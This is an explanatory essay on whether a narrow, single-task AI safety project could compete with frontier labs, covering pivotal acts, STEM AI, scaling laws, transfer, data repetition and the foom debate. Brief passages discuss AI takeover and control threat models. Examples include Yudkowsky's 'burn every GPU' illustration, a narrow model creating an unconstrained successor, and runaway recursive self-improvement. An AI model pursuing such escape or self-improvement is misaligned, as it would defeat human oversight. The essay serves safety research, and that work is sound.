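# Can a one-task AI safety project match the compute, data and researchers of frontier labs?

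## The proposal and what it has to match

Frontier labs are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. These models write software, answer medical questions, summarise contracts and do mathematics. Some people who expect general models to become dangerous have proposed a narrow project instead, which would build AI for one task or field and choose the task because completing it would lower the danger. They hope a system with one skill will be easier to control than a general one. But frontier labs spend their income from general models on chips, data and staff, and a narrow project may need the same chips and staff.

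### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious narrow projects would aim at a pivotal act, a single action taken with AI help that would greatly and lastingly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The term comes from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that AI much smarter than humans would by default kill everyone.

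In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky explains why he sets the bar so high. He argues that if a careful group builds a weak, safe system and stops there, other groups will keep building. He estimates that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, so the careful group changes nothing unless it uses its lead to stop the others. His usual example of such a "pivotal act" is an AI that burns every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

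Others reject the framing. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many people and institutions could move the world onto a safer path through many separate acts, which takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. In a comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a reader objects that the term divides possible actions into two kinds and nudges people towards heroics, which mostly do not make complex systems safer. The disagreement affects how much a project needs, because stopping every rival requires an enormously capable system before a deadline, while adding one useful defence among many requires less and can happen later.

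### An exception for biology

Yudkowsky himself has described a narrow system he might permit. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in 2023, he called for a ban on large training runs but said that, if he were completely free to write the law, he might make one exception for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text, and they would have to stop training before it began to talk or plan.

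He wrote that he would drop the idea and shut everything down if it complicated matters at all. The ban was to be indefinite and worldwide, with a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, so a biology project would have no frontier lab to keep up with. A narrow project today would accept the same restrictions without the ban's protection from competition. Those restrictions are a serious handicap, because internet text is the main training material for general models.

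### Why one task might be safer

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly competent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that beat every human driver would have both autonomy and competence, but the risk of it escaping human control would still be negligible because it could only drive. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control. On this account, a developer who gives up generality can keep superhuman skill and most of the safety.

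Testing is easier too. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to how people build them, with a bounded task, defined data, measurable outputs and an existing literature. The paper also acknowledges that building a narrow tool will often not be feasible, because the data may not exist, the task may be too new or development may cost too much. Nobody has performed a pivotal act, so a narrow project is likely to have more difficulty with novelty and missing data than a police force does.

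A developer can also build a system with broad abilities but give it only limited tasks. *Task AGI* describes a general system of this kind and lists several reasons why it might be safer than one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Users can answer its questions before and during the work. Developers can limit its power to what the job requires. If the job has a definite end, the system has no reason to keep working past it. And people may find it easier to specify a safe way to "cure cancer" than to specify everything they value. Even so, the entry describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

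The biology exception goes further, because it limits what the system can do. Yudkowsky doubts that this is easy. In *Limited AGI* (2017), he points out that a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that an engineer could build to different strengths. In *AGI Ruin*, he adds that any method for driving red cars will also drive blue cars. He also denies that any act is both weak enough to be safe in itself and strong enough to be pivotal.

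AlphaFold became extremely good at predicting protein structures without acquiring any skill at persuasion or hacking, which is a fair reply to the point about cars. But it has not stopped anyone from building dangerous AI, so it doesn't address the point about pivotal acts. It is an open question whether any task is both narrow enough to be safe, as AlphaFold's was, and consequential enough to matter. A narrow project needs such a task before its budget is worth discussing.

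### Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal partly on safety and partly on whether it could hold its own against less careful development. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, split the second matter in two:

- Training competitiveness concerns the making of the system. A proposal has it if a team with a reasonable lead could afford the training procedure without throwing the whole lead away.
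- Performance competitiveness concerns the finished system. A proposal has it if the result would satisfy the uses for which people want advanced AI, for example by filling the economic niches that they want AGI to fill.

A proposal needs a safe method that is fast enough to finish before anyone else, and a safe product that is capable enough that people won't still want the unsafe one.

Both criteria need some adjustment for a narrow project. Hubinger defines training competitiveness for a team that is already ahead. A narrow project will usually start behind, so its method has to be efficient enough to keep up with rivals, and perhaps to gain on them. For performance competitiveness, a project that wants one result does not need customers. However, other companies will still serve the demand for general AI, so the result has to change what those companies do or protect people from it.

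One of the 11 proposals, "STEM AI", closely resembles the biology exception. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to check that the model represented nothing beyond those problems. A model with no information about people should be much less able to trick them. Hubinger warned that a model that stays within its subject could still create another model that does not.

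He left the question of training competitiveness open, saying it would depend on how hard scientific problems are for the best learning algorithms compared with language or robotics. He noted real progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but thought it remained to be seen whether this would extend to harder problems.

He called performance competitiveness one of the biggest sticking points, since confining the system to science could massively limit its usefulness. But he thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything that other forms of AI could produce. Such advances might also give their owners a decisive advantage, which they could use to invest heavily in making other AI safe.

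Hubinger's more serious worry was that new technology from STEM AI might make dangerous general AI easier to build without making it safer. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, requires thinking about people, so STEM AI was the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help with it. He suggested steering the system towards applications such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but was unsure that this was possible or would help.

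Later events have partly answered his question about training, and the answer is awkward for the proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. These were general-purpose reasoning systems, built on language models, that the companies had specialised for mathematics. STEM AI rules out most of the text that language models learn from.

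### The inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and a project takes two years to match today's largest run, frontier runs will by then use about 25 times as much compute.

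A token is the unit of data a language model reads, roughly a short word or part of one. Developers measure the size of a text collection in tokens. For a model of proteins or genes, a token may be a single amino acid or letter of DNA.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on an enormous and varied body of data. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

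Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. For instance, a hospital could train a general model further on X-ray images. Fine-tuning uses much less compute than pretraining but more human labour. In one form, distillation, a model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to train another highly capable one. Distillation alone cannot produce a model more capable than the best existing ones, because it needs a stronger model to imitate.

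An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best of them trail the best closed models by only several months. A narrow project could start from one and skip pretraining. But it would lose part of its safety case, because an open-weight language model has already learned from internet text, which both Yudkowsky's exception and STEM AI were meant to exclude.

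### Three questions that people confuse

People who disagree about whether a narrow project can compete are often answering different questions. Some ask whether it can match a frontier lab's total resources, which looks hopeless, but much of that total goes to other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the compute of the largest developers into research, training and inference (running finished models). Compute used to answer customers' questions is not available for training a biology model.

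It is fairer to compare the project's compute with what the lab uses for the same task. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 to serve customers, 480 to develop general models and 20 for biology. A narrow project with 40 units has 4% of the lab's total compute but twice what the lab uses for biology. Which is ahead in biology depends on transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on others. If none of the general work helps with biology, the project leads by 40 units to 20, but if a tenth of it helps, the lab has the equivalent of 68 units and leads. Much of the dispute over narrow projects is about the size of that fraction, which Eric Michaud and colleagues have studied through training experiments.

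Resources only partly determine who finishes first, which also depends on when each project starts and whether any lab is attempting the same task. The project could lose to a frontier lab in two ways. If a lab completes the biology task first, the project has wasted its money, but the world may still get the benefit. If a lab builds the dangerous general system that the project was supposed to guard against before the project finishes, the project has failed, however far ahead it was in biology.

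### Four positions

Most views on whether a narrow project could keep up come down to one of these, or a mixture:

- Breadth and scale win, because a model that learns from everything picks up skills that carry over to any single task. The frontier labs will then solve the project's problem as a by-product, probably before the project does.
- A small team with a better idea wins, because extra chips do not rescue a wrong method. This is the bet behind Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started in 2024 to pursue a single goal.
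- One task is cheap enough, because a system that does one thing can be smaller, and can learn from less data, than a system that does everything. The project has to afford only what the task requires, and the size of the labs' budgets hardly matters.
- The project can build on other people's models, by downloading an open-weight model or paying for access to a closed one, and spend its own money only on the last stage. It gets the benefit of the labs' investment at a small fraction of the price, but it depends on what they choose to release.

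## What scaling laws predict for a model with one task

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Researchers train many small models, measure each one's error and fit a curve to the results. Developers then use the curve to plan a run they can afford only once. These formulas are the main quantitative support for the view that broad, large-scale projects will outperform narrow ones. They also indicate which shortages would hurt a narrow project most.

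### The formula for pretraining

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to more than 400 language models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- Loss is the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. For each token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A typical probability of 18% gives a loss of about 1.7.
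- N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because a sentence can continue in more than one way.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. A sets how large this error is and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
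- B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data, and B and β play the same roles.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as compute grows, developers should double the data whenever they double the model's size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant because α and β are nearly equal. DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher,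 an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, using a similar amount of compute.

The training text was general: web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The DeepMind team has confirmed that its fitting program stopped too early. Rounding β to 0.28 made the published fit worse still. The new constants support DeepMind's practical advice, since they imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the published ones imply about 70.

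### Ten billion tokens against ten trillion

Suppose a narrow project has 10 billion tokens and a frontier lab has 10 trillion. With the published constants, the project's data term is 410.7 divided by 10,000,000,000^0.28, or about 0.65, and the lab's is about 0.09. This term does not depend on model size (N), so a larger model would not reduce the project's 0.65.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Model term | Data term | Loss |
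|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.354 | 0.651 | 2.695 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.034 | 0.651 | 2.375 |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.354 | 0.094 | 2.138 |

Training the second and third models takes the same compute, a thousand times as much as the first. Using that compute on more data gives a clearly better result than using it on a bigger model. Even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 2.34 on 10 billion tokens, which is worse than a billion-parameter model on 10 trillion. The revised constants narrow the gap (2.28 against 2.21) but don't reverse it. A project that is short of data therefore can't make up for it with compute, at least not by training a bigger model.

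These figures are extrapolated from experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. But the general pattern does not depend on the exact constants. At the published β, a developer needs about 12 times as much data to halve the data term.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a project with 10 billion tokens of data would train a model of 500 million parameters, using about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The run for xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 17 million times as much compute. A project with so little data has little use for a frontier lab's chips in pretraining, so its lack of chips does not hold it back.

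### Why losses on different data don't compare

A biology model with 10 billion tokens would not necessarily have a loss of 2.4, and its loss could not be compared directly with a frontier model's 2.1, because E measures how unpredictable a particular kind of data is and the other constants also depend on the data. For example, a protein model guessing at random among the 20 common amino acids would have a loss of about 3.0, while a text model guessing at random from Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4, even though neither has learned anything.

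Differences in vocabulary are only part of the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues also measured Chinchilla in bits per byte, a unit that accounts for different ways of dividing text into tokens. Chinchilla scored 0.337 on code from GitHub and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems, but that doesn't make it three times better at programming than at mathematics. Code is full of repeated phrases and closing brackets, which are easy to predict, unlike the digits of an answer.

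When the team repeated part of the analysis on GitHub code alone, it again found that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates. The advice on dividing a compute budget between the two may therefore hold for a specialised dataset, but the project would have to measure its own scaling constants. To find out whether its model is better than a frontier lab's, it would have to test both on the same task.

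Loss is also an average over all tokens, and only some of them matter for a one-task project. A general model could have a very low loss and still be bad at the project's task. The comparison between a general model and a one-task model therefore depends on how much general data helps with that task.

### What other data is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on this for one case. They trained models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some started from scratch and others had first learned from English text. For each pretrained model, the team worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They called this the effective data transferred, and it followed a simple formula:

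D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is again the number of parameters. The exponents α and β are different quantities from Hoffmann's exponents of the same names. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 18.2 × 2,630, or about 910 million characters. Pretraining on English therefore has the same effect as adding 91 times as much Python as the developer had. With 100 million characters of Python, the benefit falls to about 14 times. General data helps most when specialised data is scarce, as it would be for many narrow projects.

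The English text was 24 billion characters long, so in the first case each character of English was worth about 4% of a character of Python. These small contributions added up because there was so much English. The imaginary lab described earlier uses 20 units of compute on biology and 480 on general models. If 4% of the general work carried over, the lab would roughly match a project that used 40 units on biology alone.

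Pretraining helps more when its data is closer to the task. When the team replaced half the English with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. With the same 10 million characters of Python, pretraining was then equivalent to having about 2.6 billion more characters. Larger models also benefit more from pretraining. In the English-to-Python case, making the model ten times larger increased that benefit about as much as using a hundred times more Python.

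These numbers may not apply to proteins or genomes, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, which contains English in its comments and function names. They say the formula might not hold for other pairs of pretraining and target data. It also covers only cases where data is scarce. With plentiful Python, pretraining harmed the smaller models, which never caught up with similar models trained from scratch. The team called this "ossification", as if the earlier training had hardened the weights. A narrow project with abundant data of its own may therefore lose nothing by skipping pretraining on internet text.

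A later formula puts a limit on transfer. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses

loss = (G + A/p^α)/f^β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the term A/p^α shrinks to nothing but G remains. After that only more fine-tuning data reduces the loss. If this formula is right, a frontier lab with unlimited general text would still need specialised data, and a project that owned the only good collection would have something to bargain with.

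### Repeating scarce data

Hoffmann's formula assumes that the model trains on each token about once. A project short of data can train for several epochs, or complete passes through its data, which lets compute substitute for data to a limited extent.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find that point. Up to four epochs, repeated data was almost as good as new data. One of their models, with 8.7 billion parameters, went through 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model given 178 billion different tokens. They described the decline in value with this formula:

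D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new data that would be worth the same. R* came out at about 15. For a project with 10 billion tokens, four epochs are worth about 37 billion new tokens and 16 epochs about 105 billion. No number of epochs is worth more than 160 billion. Putting 160 billion into Hoffmann's formula gives a data term of about 0.30, less than half the original 0.65 but still three times the frontier lab's 0.09. (This mixes constants from two studies, so it is only a rough guide.)

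*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that Muennighoff's formula wrongly assumes extra training never makes a model worse. In practice, a model can start to memorise its training data and get worse at predicting new data.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated data directly on small models. A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as new data. In models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as new ones after four or five epochs. In models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, that took about ten epochs. The largest useful compute budget is quite small for 500 million unique tokens, where they predict the lowest loss from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. They predict that more compute would make the result worse,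 whether it went to a larger model or to more epochs. More predictable text also lost its value faster under repetition, so repetition would help less in fields whose data is highly regular.

Chai and Xiong used the same training method throughout, but a better method moves the limit. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 257 million parameters on only 100 million unique tokens. They strengthened its weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small and discourages memorising, and retuned the rest of the training to match. The loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42. They then hid random parts of the input during some of the training. On their larger datasets, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. A small team could do both without a frontier lab's budget.

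But Xu and colleagues also found that Hoffmann's formula is wrong about the effect of a data shortage. The formula adds the model term and the data term separately, so a given shortage should raise the loss by the same amount for every model. In their experiments, the increase was greater for larger models, which could have absorbed missing data that a small model could not. In the limit of very large models, their fit implies that ten times as much unique data removes only about a quarter of the avoidable loss. Their experiments stopped at 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to models at frontier scale.

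### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

A project can make its own training data for some tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If a program called a verifier can check automatically whether an answer is right, the supply of scored attempts depends mainly on compute. Tasks with a verifier are the clearest case in which a project might be able to make up for a shortage of data by buying more compute.

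The returns follow a different formula. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the model approaches the ceiling. If B is 1, using nine times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain, and reaching 99% takes eleven times as much compute as that. Extra compute cannot take the model past A, so the developer has to change something else about the run to raise it.

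A small project may never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the curve usually flattens late, beyond the budget of most projects with limited compute. The paper finds that the S-curve and a simpler law, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, both fit the observed runs closely. Predictions from both were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute in the fitted data, but varied more in coding and planning.

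That is a short range, since frontier training compute doubles in a little over five months. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that in Craftax, a survival game used to test learning agents, the best trade-off between compute and performance did not follow one straight line on a logarithmic scale throughout training. A narrow project that relies on reinforcement learning can probably estimate what its next run will achieve, but not what it would take to finish the task.

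### Fewer skills to learn

All of these laws describe how error falls but don't explain why. One explanation is much more favourable to narrow projects. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method of adding numbers, and the network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful all the time and others very rarely, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

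A smooth scaling law can emerge from these discrete steps if the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, and those errors add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. Each new skill therefore reduces the total by a little less than the one before. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model. The amount of data needed grows faster, as n^(1+α), because the model has to see enough examples of the rarer skills to learn them.

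Suppose a skill in molecular biology ranks millionth by usefulness in general web text but thousandth in a collection of biology papers. If α is one third and the same pattern holds in both collections, a model trained on the biology papers would need a thousandth of the parameters and a ten-thousandth of the data to learn that skill. Then 10 billion tokens of biology would do as much for the skill as 100 trillion tokens of general text, which would turn a narrow project's disadvantage in data into an advantage. These ranks are invented, and nobody has measured them for a task that might reduce the danger from AI.

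The saving shrinks if the task depends on many common skills. A model that reads biology papers also has to know English, some arithmetic and some statistics, and general text teaches all of these. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence may need none of them. Skills may also build on one another, so a narrow model might have trouble learning the advanced ones alone. Michaud and colleagues later tested this on artificial parity problems.

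The theory has some support. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on toy datasets, then sorted a language model's behaviour into skills using its gradients (the changes training would make to its weights). The frequencies of those skills roughly followed the kind of curve the theory predicts, though they called this finding tentative. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than fully learning one at a time.

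Xu and colleagues turned the idea into a scaling law for scarce data. With U for unique tokens, their formula is

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The shortage of parameters and the shortage of data are now in the same bracket, so whichever is worse limits the number of skills the model can learn. The constant ρ sets how abruptly one limit gives way to the other. They fitted several laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 for the Hoffmann form, 0.015 for the plain quantization form and 0.006 for their own. These results are decent evidence that something like skills explains the curves, at least in small models.

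However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. None of this tests whether a real task needs few skills. A project would have to find that out for its own task, and the answer could easily differ between folding proteins and stopping a rival from building dangerous AI.

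### The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate

A more radical reply is that a new algorithm might not follow today's scaling laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had the classic argument over this in late 2008. MIRI later collected their blog posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a sudden, runaway improvement.

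Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable AI could redesign itself, and that each improved version would be better at designing the next. The process might take weeks or even hours, and one small group could go from an unremarkable program to one that nobody else could match. If so, a small project needs to find the right design before its rivals do, but it doesn't need their resources.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders plan to build tools that help them build better tools, keep the improvements secret and emerge only when they are productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the work of improving computers. Engelbart's team built the first computer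 mouse the public had seen, along with early versions of hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having become radically more productive than anyone else.

Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a main idea, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, so even a look at modern software would not have helped him much. A small team can have the main idea decades early and still be unable to supply the small insights.

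He then listed conditions that would put one competitor far ahead of the others. The lead would be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if it depends on many minor ones or if information leaks to rivals. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why an AI should have more of a cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

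Language models have so far developed more as Hanson described. They came from a large research community that shared its methods, and they improved through steady increases in scale and many refinements. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much earlier and faster than he had argued it would. He may still be right about how fast recursive self-improvement would be, but that would not necessarily help a small project. If AI systems do the research, the developer with the best systems and the most chips to run them starts with an advantage.

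Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their argument in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw it as support for his view that a simple design could achieve a great deal. Hanson doubted that success at one game revealed much about how complicated general intelligence is. Researchers on a narrow project could accept Hanson's objection and still find the result encouraging, because they need only one skill. But most useful tasks lack a perfect verifier like the one Go has.

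### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, revived the case for a small group in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that today's scaling curves are irrelevant to the AI that will matter most.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. In his view, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet the same design has produced farming, science and spacecraft. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, that large language models lack it, and that someone will eventually find it. He points out that transformers (the design behind today's language models) and an older kind of network had different scaling curves in the scaling-law research of 2020.

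Byrnes guesses that training a system with human-level ability from scratch might take one consumer gaming GPU, and a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the new approach starts to look impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. He says these guesses are based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend the compute estimate in the essay.

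Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet, because an idea can look simple in hindsight and still take a lot of work to discover, as many mathematical proofs did. He expects language models to help only in the way that ordinary research tools do, rather than to find the new algorithm before a small team does.

Readers raised others. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer now match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another answered that those designs might all share the same limitation because they all take the same general approach. A third noted that a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, very roughly the amount of computing a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 within five years. Many small groups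 could afford to experiment at that scale. (At the same price, the compute-optimal run on 10 billion tokens would cost about $20.)

Hanson's 2008 argument is probably the most serious challenge to Byrnes. If a working system needs thousands of small insights on top of the main one, 30 person-years is far too little. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already written some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become useful as soon as someone understood the general principle. In a July 2026 note, he adds that to the extent language models have needed a long series of refinements, this is because of a reliance on data and compute that brain-like AI would not share. Neither reply can be tested until someone has the algorithm, and so far more of the historical evidence supports Hanson.

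Even if Byrnes is right, his argument offers little to a narrow project. The algorithm he describes could learn anything, so a team that found it would have built a general system and would face all the dangers it had hoped to avoid by choosing one task. Byrnes thinks alignment has to be worked out before anyone finds the algorithm, because there would be almost no time afterwards. The frontier labs would lose their advantage in chips, but they would lose it to every other team as well as to the safety project.

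### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale over cleverness in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he argued that general methods that use more computation win in the end, and by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls, and someone else overtakes them with a simpler method and more compute. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

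Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about methods, and a general method can have a single task, so the essay does not rule out specialised AI, although people often cite it against the idea. The chess and Go programs that won only played chess or Go. They won by using large-scale search and learning, where earlier programs had relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. A narrow project could do the same if it had enough compute for its one task, and either enough data or a verifier. The essay is still a fair warning to any project that plans to make up for a lack of chips with expert knowledge. It also goes against the hope, which Byrnes and Ilya Sutskever share in different forms, that a better idea can beat a bigger budget.

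## Experiments on narrow and broad training

A narrow project saves money only if a model can learn the project's task without first learning much else. The quantization model of scaling, whose lead author was Eric Michaud, treats skills as separate items, so a developer could in principle teach only the useful ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call this assumption of independence one of the model's main limitations. People usually learn simple skills first and build harder ones from them. The three researchers tested whether neural networks sometimes have to do the same, and whether a developer can extract a narrow model from a general one after training.

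### A task made of simpler tasks

The networks had to find the parity of the digits at certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s. The parity is 1 if those digits include an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they include an even number. The networks had to learn from examples which positions mattered. Extra digits at the front, called control bits, acted as switches. Each switch stood for its own set of positions, and when several were on, the network had to find the parity of the digits in all of their positions together.

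A small version might have two switches and eight digits. Switch A covers positions 1, 4 and 6, switch B covers positions 2, 5 and 8, and positions 3 and 7 never matter. For the string 10110011, the answers are:

| Switches on | Positions that count | Digits there | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

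The separate answers for A and B give the answer to the combined question. They are 0 and 1, which contain a single 1, so the combined answer is 1. A network that can already do A and B only has to combine two digits instead of six.

The main experiment used 64 digits and four switches with four positions each, so the combined task depended on 16 of the 64 digits. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Even a network that has found 15 of the right positions does no better than a coin toss, because the missing digit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged.

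Michaud and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers (rows of artificial neurons between the input and the output) of 128 neurons each. They trained 40 of these networks, differing only in their random starting points, on an even mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Twenty-seven learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When the team trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they trained on at least five times as many examples of it as the networks given the mixture, only a fifth of which was the combined task.

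Earlier research on a simpler parity task found that the error stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. If a real task behaved like this, a project that trained only on its final goal could spend its whole budget without seeing the error fall, and would have no way to tell whether more compute would help.

The team thinks the first layer of a successful network works out the four simple answers and the next layer combines them, so the network only has to find the parity of four digits, never of all 16 directly. To check this, they tried networks with a single hidden layer. Only 19 of 40 learned the combined task, and much more slowly. Widening the single layer until the network had as many parameters as the two-layer version didn't help (16 of 40 learned the task), so the second layer itself seems to matter.

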